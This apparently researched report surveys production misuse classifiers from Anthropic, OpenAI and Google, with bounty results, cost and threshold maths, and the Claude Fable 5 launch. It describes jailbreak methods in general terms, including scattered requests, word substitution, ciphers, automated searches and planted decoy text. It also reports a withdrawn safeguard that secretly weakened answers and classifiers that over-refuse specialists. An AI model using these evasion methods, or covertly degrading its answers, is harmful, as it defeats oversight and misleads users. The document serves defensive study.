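Anthropic has tested its production classifiers against roughly this attacker by paying people to break them. The participants could only send prompts and read the replies, and they tried to get answers to specific questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company paid most for a universal jailbreak, which works on most questions in a domain. A non-expert trying to make a weapon needs correct answers at many steps and usually can't tell when an answer is wrong, so a trick that works on one question is much less useful than one that works on nearly all.

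### Training classifiers from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first generation of these defences. Sharma and colleagues start with a list of written rules, called a constitution, that divides topics into harmful ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and harmless ones, such as explaining high-school chemistry. A language model without safety training then writes requests that cover the rules, along with answers to them. Sharma and colleagues translate and paraphrase these examples, rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks, and add new attacks generated automatically. They train the classifiers on the resulting examples and a pool of ordinary harmless text.

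With this method, a company can respond to a new threat by changing the rules and generating new data, without waiting for real people to ask for weapons. The harmless rules mostly limit false alarms, because they produce allowed examples that are close to the forbidden topics.

The first generation had two classifiers. The input classifier read the prompt. The output classifier read only the answer and, after every token, scored how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, so the system could stop an answer partway through. During training, Sharma and colleagues gradually replaced the current score with the highest score so far, because the system couldn't undo a decision to stop.

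### How the first generation did

In the first bounty programme, 183 active participants tried to get a prototype to answer ten questions, for up to $15,000 each. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). An automated grader compared each answer with those of a model without safeguards and counted it as a success if it scored at least half as well on the relevant details. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report succeeded on more than five.

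The prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it far too broad to deploy. The successful jailbreaks were also less harmful than they appeared, because the best participants mostly exploited the grader. They reworded questions to be nearly innocent, or got very long answers that scored points because of their length. One apparent universal jailbreak came from a bug in which the output classifier correctly flagged the answer, but the system still let participants receive up to 128 more tokens.

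Sharma and colleagues then built a version efficient and precise enough to deploy. On automatically generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons, it cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, which was not statistically significant, and computing costs rose by 23.7%. Some of the jailbreaks were designed to get past classifiers in general, but none was adapted to the finished classifiers.

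In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a classifier-protected model to answer eight questions. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. For five days nobody got through all eight, but then four participants did, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a nearly universal one. Anthropic pointed out that the demo was easier than a real attack because participants got immediate grades, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week and didn't investigate accounts that kept triggering them, as it otherwise could have.

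### Why the question and answer belong together

Cunningham and colleagues set out to fix two weaknesses in this first generation of classifiers. Attackers got past the input classifier by scattering the pieces of a request through a long, harmless-looking text, and past the output classifier by having the model replace telltale words in its answer with innocent ones.

An exchange classifier makes both attacks harder. It scores the prompt, then keeps scoring the answer as the model writes it, with the prompt still in view. A substituted word is easier to recognise next to the instruction that introduced it, and a scattered request often becomes recognisable once the model starts to reassemble it. Cunningham and colleagues built their exchange classifier without special training, by having their usual input classifier read the answer as well. This used about 50% more computation, because a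 larger model now read the answers.

Participants found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the separate classifiers and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Four of the 13 attacks on the separate classifiers worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours each to find. One of the two attacks on the exchange classifier also worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

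### Screening cheaply with a cascade

The next system was the cascade, in which a small exchange classifier screens traffic for a larger one. It refuses a request only if both stages fire, so its recall is:

r = r₁ · r₂

Here r₁ is the recall of the first stage, which takes less compute, and r₂ is the share of the harmful cases it passes on that the second stage catches. With r₁ = 99% and r₂ = 95%, the cascade catches r₁ × r₂, or about 94%, of harmful cases. If r₁ drops to 50%, even a perfect second stage can't bring the cascade's recall above 50%.

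Developers can keep r₁ high by setting a low threshold, because a false alarm at the first stage only leads to some extra computation. Cunningham and colleagues' first stage was about a third of the size of the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit of computation for each exchange it checks, the cascade uses an average of 1/3 + 0.1, or about 0.43 units per exchange, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that. The cascade used 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier, but much of the saving came from newer and better-optimised models.

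Participants in the bounty programme found five serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, but none got the protected model to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

### A probe that scores every token

Since screening was most of the cost, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the small classifier with a probe. At each token t, the probe computes a weighted sum of the main model's activations from all layers:

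z_t = ⟨w, h_t⟩ + b

By one estimate, this takes about 377,000 operations per token for an open model with 27 billion parameters. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations.

Single tokens can score high by accident, so the probe averages the last 16 scores. If one token scores 10 and the other fifteen score −2, the average is −1.25, and a probe with a threshold of 0 doesn't fire. In deployment, Anthropic uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because it requires storing only one number.

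The labels cause another problem. Each training exchange has a single label, harmful or harmless, but harmful exchanges usually begin with harmless words. Suppose two exchanges start with the same polite question about chemistry and only one turns dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score halfway between harmful and harmless on the shared opening, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the training error at each token by:

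w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s / τ)

Here z̄_t is the averaged score, and τ, which is set to 1, controls how strongly the weight concentrates on high scores. If an exchange had only two scored positions, with scores of −4 and 4, the second would get 99.97% of the weight. In a harmful exchange, the probe can therefore score the opening low without much penalty as long as it gives a high score later. In a harmless exchange, one confident false alarm gets nearly all the weight. This weighting suits a system in which one alarm is enough to stop the answer.

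### Combining detectors that make different mistakes

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, with every detector set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. Attacks got past the probe about 1.4% of the time, a lower rate than for the cascade's small classifier and nearly as low as for the large one. But the probe raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions.

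Averaging the scores of the probe and the large classifier worked better than using either alone or averaging the two text classifiers. Suppose the threshold is 0 and an attack lowers the classifier's score to −3 while the probe's stays at 5. The average is 1, so the combination still flags the attack. Averaging can't help if the attack pushes both scores below the threshold. On these exchanges, the two text classifiers ranked the attacks more similarly than the probe and the large classifier did, so the probe was more likely than the other text classifier to make up for the large classifier's misses.

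One likely reason is that a text classifier has to interpret disguised text by itself, while a probe can use what the main model has already computed. In a summary of this research, Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool, because manipulating a model's internal representations is much harder than manipulating its output. Bailey and colleagues' experiments suggest that this holds only for attackers who have to use real text, since those with white-box access fooled probes easily.

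In the final system, the probe reads everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the large classifier. The system then combines their scores:

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

### Comparing the four systems

| System | Compute, relative to the first | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries | Production refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
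| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

People looking for weaknesses in the final system spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts, called red-team queries. They again had eight target questions and rewards of up to $35,000. They found one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak.

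The saving in computation is the clearest result. If the first generation added 23.7% to the computation needed to run a model, 3.5% of that overhead is about 0.8%, close to Anthropic's figure of roughly 1%.

The evidence on vulnerabilities is weaker because the counts are small. At the first system's rate, the 198,000 attempts on the final system would be expected to find about four vulnerabilities, but they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The three newer systems had eight vulnerabilities between them, compared with about 19 expected at that rate, so judging the question and answer together probably helped. But the counts are too small to establish that the final system is more robust than the cascade. The tests also differed, because Anthropic changed the rewards and replaced half of the questions before testing the cascade, and the systems protected different Claude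 models.

The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports a drop of 87%, from the 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the first-generation system and ran it on production traffic, it refused only 0.073%, and from that baseline the drop is about a third. The final system also refused slightly more than the two versions just before it. Even at a refusal rate of 0.05%, most refusals can be mistakes when harmful requests are very rare.

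### The attack that got through

In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, reported a test with 25 harmful biology prompts. One automated black-box attack evaded the company's deployed classifiers in 92% to 100% of cases, depending on the Claude model, and reduced the models' accuracy on harmless biology questions by less than 5%. Most of the other 27 jailbreaks they tried almost never got past the classifiers.

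This result is compatible with the January one because the two tests measured different things. Vulnerabilities per thousand queries measure how hard it is to find a working attack, while the evasion rate measures how well an attack works once someone has found it. An attacker might need 200,000 attempts to find one method that then works 95% of the time, which would produce a low vulnerability rate and a high evasion rate. In the earlier formula, the recall r can be close to 1 on average across all attempted attacks and close to 0 on the best attack found.

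The attackers were also different. The January figures come from a bounty programme in which people looked for jailbreaks, while the later attack used an automated search. Experts with automated tools had already beaten the cascade, according to a footnote in the January paper.

The 92% to 100% figure is the share of exchanges that the classifier didn't flag, or 1 − r. It may differ from the success rate of a real attack because it doesn't measure how often the model gave useful help with those 25 prompts, and it leaves out account bans. Zhu and colleagues describe the target as a deployed exchange classifier for biology, so the result may not cover the probe.

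On this evidence, production classifiers protect mainly by making a working attack hard to find. That should stop most people, including many with some skill and a financial incentive. It does much less against a well-resourced attacker who finds one, or against anyone who gets the attack from them before the company fixes the weakness.

### Does getting past the classifier spoil the answer?

Evasion matters less if the disguise confuses the model as well as the classifier. In the January paper, Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer. The attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

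Zhu and colleagues studied the same effect with 28 jailbreaks and five benchmarks of harmless biology questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from people who had attacked deployed safeguards, and 19 of them used a cipher. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 at maximum effort lost 7.7%. Stronger models lose less partly because they can decode disguised questions that weaker ones can't.

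The larger losses in January are consistent with this. They come from an older model, two elaborate attacks and one benchmark, GPQA Diamond, which requires the most reasoning. Across all five models in the May study, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and by 12.0% on the benchmark that requires the least reasoning. Jailbreaks that added more text to the prompt also tended to reduce accuracy more.

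Most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past the classifiers, though, so an attacker's results would differ from the average over all of them. Of those that did, one elaborate cipher had evasion rates of 52% to 92% but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. Another attack reached an evasion rate of 84% on two of the three models and reduced accuracy by 10% to 14%. The automated attack evaded the classifiers more often and reduced accuracy less. Its more evasive versions also reduced accuracy no more than its less evasive ones, so an attacker who has it can almost completely avoid the tradeoff between evasion and accuracy.

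The loss may be larger on longer tasks. In a preliminary test with a version of Opus 4.6 working as an agent, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average. Zhu and colleagues still advise developers not to rely on this effect when arguing that a model is safe to release.

### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

OpenAI also uses a cascade, but its first stage looks for a topic instead of signs of an attack. The GPT-5 system card (2025) describes a fast classifier that determines whether a conversation is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model checks the answer and blocks it if it falls into a forbidden category. To get past the first stage, an attacker has to hide the subject, which is probably harder than hiding a harmful purpose. However, the reasoning model, which takes more compute, also has to check answers to harmless biology questions.

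OpenAI's tests of the two stages gave these results:

| Stage | Task | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Recognise conversations about biology | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Recognise dangerous biology, on hard cases | 83.8% | 64.7% |

Multiplying the two recall figures gives about 80%. This is only a rough estimate of the whole system's recall, because the stages had different test sets, and the second set deliberately included jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. The main model also refuses many of these requests.

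OpenAI hired 19 people with doctorates in biology-related fields to look for jailbreaks. In about 380 hours they reported 46, three of which OpenAI judged to contain practically useful information. OpenAI says its monitor would have blocked those three. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body with access to the monitor's design and reasoning, found one jailbreak that evaded every layer of safeguards. OpenAI said it was fixing the weakness, and that anyone developing the attack in practice would have triggered enough alerts to lose their account.

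OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a newer version of the same design for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Several topic classifiers now run side by side, some on the model's activations, and the system passes a conversation to the second stage if any of them fires. As with the OR-rule in gated steering, this raises recall but passes on more harmless traffic. For higher-risk uses, other classifiers monitor the activations while the model writes. If they fire, the system pauses the answer and runs a second check, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. A false alarm here briefly delays the answer.

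Four private red-teaming firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's automated searches found new jailbreaks that produced help developing software exploits, and the company then added protections against them. Those searches had access to the model's reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies, which outsiders can't see. OpenAI also thinks any model built with deep learning probably has some universal jailbreaks.

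In an outside test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But the share of harmless requests it answered fell from 99% to 95.3%. The test counts refusals by the model together with blocks by the monitors, so it doesn't measure the detectors' effect separately.

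Adding layers helps less if an attacker can work out how to beat each one separately. *STACK* reports that attacking an open-source pipeline one layer at a time succeeded 71% of the time with black-box access and 33% of the time with no access to the target.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind has concentrated on probes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as people who attack them.

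Long prompts were a major problem. Some of the test prompts had more than 900,000 tokens, with a harmful request somewhere in the harmless code. A simple probe averages its score over the whole prompt. If ten tokens score 5 and 900,000 score −1, the average is still almost exactly −1, so the probe doesn't fire. Using the highest score instead solves this but causes false alarms, because a very long prompt will often contain some harmless token with a high score. One probe of this kind caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of harmless long prompts.

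Kramár and colleagues' preferred probe is a compromise. It computes a weighted average over each run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest of these averages. They could train it on short prompts alone, which matters because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. This is how it compared with a simple averaging probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a classifier:

| Error | Averaging probe | Preferred probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
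|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Published jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
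| Attacks rewritten by an AI model missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The preferred probe is comparable to Flash overall and costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run, but its recall varies widely with the kind of attack. It missed 2.4% of published jailbreaks but 42.5% of requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Gemini had only one try at each request and got no feedback from the probe, so this is a mild test. A more elaborate attack that used feedback did not work significantly better.

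These results also depend on the threshold, which Kramár and colleagues set by giving false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as much weight as missed attacks.

They also combined the probe with a language model in a cascade that differs from Anthropic's. The system lets a prompt through if the probe's score is very low, flags it if the score is very high, and sends it to the language model only if the score falls in between. When about 8% of prompts went to Flash, the combination had a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

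This work informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. The cascade alone can't do much about these attacks, because one that pushes the probe's score below the lower threshold gets through without the language model checking it.

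## What do false alarms cost, and how do they limit the detector?

Every developer who sets a threshold has to judge how much a false alarm matters compared with a missed attack, as Kramár and colleagues did for their Gemini probe. The expected cost per exchange has two parts:

cost = π(1 − r)·M + (1 − π)·f·F

Here π is the share of exchanges that are attacks, r is the recall, f is the false positive rate, M is the harm from a missed attack and F is the harm from a false alarm. The first term is the harm from missed attacks and the second is the harm from false alarms. The formula assumes the action stops every attack the detector catches.

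Suppose 10 million exchanges include 100 attacks, and the developer can choose between three thresholds for the same detector:

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Missed attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.01% | 20 | about 1,000 |
| Middle | 95% | 0.1% | 5 | about 10,000 |
| Low | 99% | 1% | 1 | about 100,000 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle stops 15 more attacks and adds about 9,000 false alarms, or 600 for each extra attack stopped. Lowering it from middle to low stops only four more and adds about 90,000 false alarms, or 22,500 for each. The number of false alarms per attack rises because the remaining attacks look more and more like ordinary requests. Each step is worthwhile only if a missed attack does more harm than the false alarms added to stop it.

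### Most alarms are false

At the middle threshold, the detector classifies 99.9% of exchanges correctly, yet almost all of its alarms are false. It catches 95 attacks and also fires on about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless exchanges. The share of alarms that are real is:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Only 95 of about 10,095 alarms are real, a precision of 0.94%. Raising recall to catch all 100 attacks would increase precision to only 1%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% while still catching 95 attacks would increase it to 8.7%. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could fire on only about one in 105,000 harmless exchanges.

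People tend to focus on how accurate a test is and forget how rare the thing it tests for is. Psychologists and statisticians call this the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) examines the problem in software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. Its example is a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even if the software flagged all 20, it would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be.

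Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits the usefulness of intrusion detection software more than recall does. One of his reasons was that a security officer who repeatedly investigates alarms and finds nothing will start to ignore them, even with time to check them all. He mentions security lore that the best time to get past an ordinary alarm system is during the day, when the guards are used to false alarms. He acknowledges that his intrusion rates were assumptions, but the conclusion holds for any similarly rare event.

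It carries over only partly to AI safeguards. Most of them act automatically, so there is no human reviewer for false alarms to wear down. An unnecessary refusal bothers a user just as much whether 1% or 50% of the other alarms are real. In the example, the safeguard interrupts one harmless exchange in 1,000 and catches 95% of attacks, a tradeoff many companies would accept.

Low precision is a much bigger problem when people have to review the alarms. At five minutes each, 10,095 alarms would take about 840 hours to review, or nearly nine hours for every real attack. Low precision also matters when the response to an alarm is severe. If the company banned every account that triggered an alarm, it would ban about 100 innocent users for each attacker, assuming one alarm per account.

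### How the action changes the best threshold

Let p be the probability that a particular exchange is an attack, and B the harm that the action would prevent if it is one. Acting prevents p·B of harm on average and costs (1 − p)·F, so it is worthwhile when:

p > F / (F + B)

Suppose B is 10,000 units of harm. If a false alarm does 2 units of harm because the user gets a refusal, the safeguard should act on any exchange with more than about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being an attack. If a false alarm does 100 units because the user loses an account, the safeguard should act only when the chance is above about 1 in 100.

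The next table applies invented costs like these to the three thresholds. The last three columns give the total cost over the 10 million exchanges, with each missed attack costing 10,000:

| Action | Cost of one false alarm | High threshold | Middle threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 100 | 300,000 | 1,050,000 | 10,010,000 |
| Refusal | 2 | 202,000 | 70,000 | 210,000 |
| Fallback | 0.2 | 200,200 | 52,000 | 30,000 |
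| Second check | 0.01 | 200,010 | 50,100 | 11,000 |

The high threshold is best for bans, the middle one for refusals, and the low one for fallbacks and second checks. A developer who switches from refusals to fallbacks could therefore raise recall from 95% to 99% without improving the detector. The first stage of a cascade can also use the low threshold, despite its many false alarms, because a flag at that stage only triggers a second check.

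But a mild action may also prevent less harm. If the fallback model gave attackers half as much harmful help as the main model, the total cost would be 527,000 at the middle threshold and 525,000 at the low one, so the low threshold would have almost no advantage. If it gave just as much, B would be zero and no request would be worth flagging. Bans harm innocent users a lot, but they also stop an attacker's later attempts, a benefit that the table leaves out.

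Developers can respond mildly to an account's first alarm and save the severe action for accounts that keep triggering the detector. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes something similar for computer networks. It studies how long to wait before responding to an alarm, because acting on every alarm is too expensive when attackers are rare, and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless.

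Suppose an innocent user has 100 exchanges a month and each has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. The user has about a 10% chance of triggering at least one alarm that month, but only a 0.015% chance of triggering three or more. Someone who makes ten attempts at an attack that the detector catches 95% of the time will almost certainly trigger at least three. A rule that bans accounts after three alarms therefore looks safe for innocent users, as long as false alarms are independent.

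### Who gets the false alarms

False alarms usually aren't independent. A person who asks about cooking may never trigger a biology classifier, while a toxicologist may trigger it several times a day. Suppose specialists write one exchange in 1,000, and the detector fires on half of their exchanges but only 0.05% of everyone else's. The overall false positive rate is still 0.1%, but the three-alarm rule would ban most of the specialists within days.

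Kramár and colleagues' preferred probe showed a milder version of this, flagging harmless security questions almost ten times as often as ordinary short prompts. An average false alarm rate over all traffic can therefore hide most of the harm, which falls on a small group whose work resembles the misuse. In biology and security, these are often the people who develop vaccines or fix vulnerable software.

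The risk of a false alarm also grows over a long task. A coding session with 100 exchanges has the same 10% chance of a false alarm as the innocent user's month. If an AI agent is working without supervision, one interruption may stop the task.

### False alarms on purpose

An attacker can also try to cause false alarms for other people. Anthropic's classifiers also check files and web pages, so suspicious-looking text planted in a document could cause a fallback or a refusal for anyone whose AI system opens it. This would be a denial-of-service attack, which makes a service unusable without breaking into it. The attacker doesn't need a jailbreak, because the goal is to trigger the safeguard.

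Causing false alarms may be easier than evading a detector, as it was for GPT-5 in Blandfort and Graham's experiments. They tested invented conversations rather than planted documents, so their results only roughly indicate how well an attacker could cause false alarms by planting documents.

The damage depends on the action the alarm triggers. A second check briefly delays the victim, a fallback gives them a weaker answer, and a ban could make them lose their account. The attack also works on a large scale, because one popular web page might reach thousands of AI agents. If 10,000 of them opened it and triggered an alarm, that would double the number of false alarms in the earlier example.

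An attacker might also trigger false alarms to wear down the defenders. Enough of them could hide a real alarm in the review queue or push the company to raise its threshold. In Axelsson's terms, the attacker would be creating the conditions in which guards stop responding. A developer who plans to lower the threshold because false alarms do little harm should therefore check that this would still be true if someone caused them deliberately.

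### The launch of Claude Fable 5

The first months of Claude Fable 5 show these tradeoffs in practice. Anthropic released it on June 9, 2026, along with Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, which was available only to a small group of vetted partners. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Fable 5's classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing one. Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, and users saw a notice about the switch.

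Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers oversensitive so that it could release the model sooner. Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, but on Fable 5 most requests about biology or chemistry triggered a fallback. One reason was that Fable 5 could do real research. It was better than specialised models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's shell, which is useful both for gene therapy and for designing dangerous viruses.

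Fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions, including those where Anthropic meant to catch the request, so the share of sessions with a false alarm was lower. Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus 4.8 is much better for the user than a refusal. This makes F smaller in the cost formula, which justifies a lower threshold.

A false alarm from the same classifier disrupted developers more than people using the company's own apps, though. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 explains that the apps switched models automatically. Developers who used the programming interface got a block and a reason for it, unless they had set up a fallback themselves.

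The fallback also makes false alarms harder to see in standard tests. In one test in the system card, Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of harmless requests on sensitive topics when accessed through the programming interface, compared with 0.35% for Opus 4.8. The test probably counted a reply from the fallback model as an answer, not a refusal. If so, it is a poor measure of how often people who wanted Fable 5 got Opus 4.8 instead.

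Accepting more false alarms helped Anthropic make its model much harder to misuse. In one of Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker tried to get help with short cybersecurity tasks. The attacker had up to 400 turns and could go back to an earlier point whenever a safeguard blocked it. It completed 5% of the tasks with Fable 5, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 73% with Opus 4.7. The lower threshold accounts for only part of this difference, because Fable 5's classifiers also covered more topics and had new training data.

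A public bounty programme for a similar set of safeguards on Opus 4.8 received about 100,000 attempts. Two succeeded on a single task, and none produced a universal jailbreak. But participants couldn't automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block. The UK AI Security Institute, which tested Fable 5 itself, got answers to individual harmful requests within a few hours. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack but could not reliably complete long tasks.

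### A safeguard that users couldn't see

Fable 5 launched with one more safeguard, aimed at people using it to develop competing AI models. According to the original system card, quoted by software developer Simon Willison (2026), this safeguard would make Fable 5 less effective without the user knowing, rather than switch to another model. It would do this by changing the prompt, applying steering vectors or using a small set of extra trained weights. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

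This would have been a form of gated steering meant to make the answer worse instead of getting the model to refuse. The card listed steering only as one possible method, so it is unclear how much Anthropic used it.

Anthropic said it was concerned that Fable 5 could help other developers build equally dangerous models without equally strong safeguards. The company's terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but without enforcement, the companies most willing to ignore the terms would benefit most. The classifiers were meant to target work such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train very large models, without affecting most AI research.

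Many people objected, especially to the secrecy. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the policy "appalling" and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "shockingly hostile". Critics worried that it would hinder academic research. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepted Anthropic's right to use the visible filters, though they seemed quite sensitive, but considered the hidden safeguard damaging.

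Within two days Anthropic apologised and changed the policy so that flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 and users would see a notice each time. In an explanation included in a second post by Willison (2026), the company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making it robust takes time. It said a hidden safeguard can target requests more narrowly, which had let it release the model quickly with very few false positives. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop this category of restrictions.

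The technical argument is plausible because a visible fallback gives attackers the kind of feedback that helped GPT-5 against Blandfort and Graham's probe. Suppose a detector scores requests from 0 to 100 and a plainly forbidden request scores 90. If the threshold is 80, an attacker needs to lower the score by just over 10 points. Reducing the threshold to 50 raises that to more than 40 points, but it also triggers a fallback for every harmless request that scores between 50 and 80. If attackers can't tell when they have succeeded, the developer may be able to keep the threshold at 80.

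Secrecy is a limited defence, however. A rival company could compare Fable 5's answers with another model's, or test whether the code it wrote worked. In Nasr and colleagues' study, secrecy protected the MELON detector only a little.

A hidden false alarm also does the user more harm. Someone who sees a fallback notice can rephrase the request, use another model or complain, but someone who gets a deliberately weakened answer may spend days looking for a mistake in their own work, or publish a wrong result. In the cost formula, hiding the safeguard lowers f but raises F. Hiding it also makes f harder to measure, because users can't report false alarms they don't know about. And once people know that a company sometimes weakens answers secretly, they have a reason to distrust every disappointing answer, including the vast majority that the safeguard didn't affect.

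### The Amazon report and the export controls

On June 12, a day after the change to the hidden safeguard, the US government placed export controls on both models. It had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

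The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier trained to catch the reported technique. The classifier blocks it in more than 99% of cases and sends the request to Opus 4.8. It also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

Anthropic considers what the Amazon researchers obtained to be routine defensive work. Programmers look for vulnerabilities to fix them, and Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same ones. Every model it tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion and ran the comparisons itself, but the argument is sound if the results are right, because a missed request does harm only by giving an attacker help they couldn't easily get elsewhere.

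Anthropic's explanation also relies on its safety margin, the requests that the classifier blocks even though they are probably harmless. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only these requests. By this account, the Amazon technique reached the margin but got no further. Fable 5 had a larger margin than any earlier Claude model.

But a margin only protects against techniques that shift the detector's judgement a little. A universal jailbreak, which Anthropic also discusses, would get even dangerous requests past the detector. The margin also makes a bypass hard for outsiders to judge, since a harmless answer that the classifier should have blocked looks like a failure of the safeguard. In this case, such a failure left all users without the model for 19 days. A company that expects this reaction has a strong reason to accept more false alarms, even if the requests its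 detector misses would do little harm.

### What the fallback prevents

The new classifier sends the reported requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards intervene, the user may get much the same answer anyway. B in the cost rule is then close to zero, so almost no benefit justifies a false alarm.

The system card for Fable 5 has results that show where switching models makes a difference. Anthropic ran these tests on Mythos 5, the version without the cybersecurity safeguards:

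| Task | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a known vulnerability from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| Find a way to crash up-to-date software, with no hints | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| Write a working exploit for part of the Firefox browser | 88.4% | 8.8% |

Opus 4.8 is almost as good at reproducing known vulnerabilities, so sending those requests to it prevents little harm. For writing exploits, falling back to Opus 4.8 cuts the success rate by a factor of ten. On these figures, Anthropic has a much better case for accepting false alarms to catch exploit writing than to catch the reproduction of known vulnerabilities. The tests use particular programs and measure success rates rather than harm, so they give only a rough idea of B.

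Anthropic's proposed system similarly rates a jailbreak's severity by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic published a draft in July and asked for feedback, because developers and governments had no agreed way to describe severity. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that the company sorts cybersecurity requests into ones it allows, monitors or blocks. Monitoring doesn't interrupt the user, so Anthropic can use it for requests that are too likely to be harmless to block.

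### How the settings changed

Anthropic loosened the biology classifier first, in an August 2026 update that removed most biology fallbacks. The company said that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable 5's launch by weeks or months.

After the update, Fable 5 still handed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. A classifier can't reliably separate legitimate projects in these fields from harmful ones by topic, because they may differ only in the user's intent. Anthropic points out that researchers have to grow a dangerous virus to make a live vaccine against it, and that the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom.

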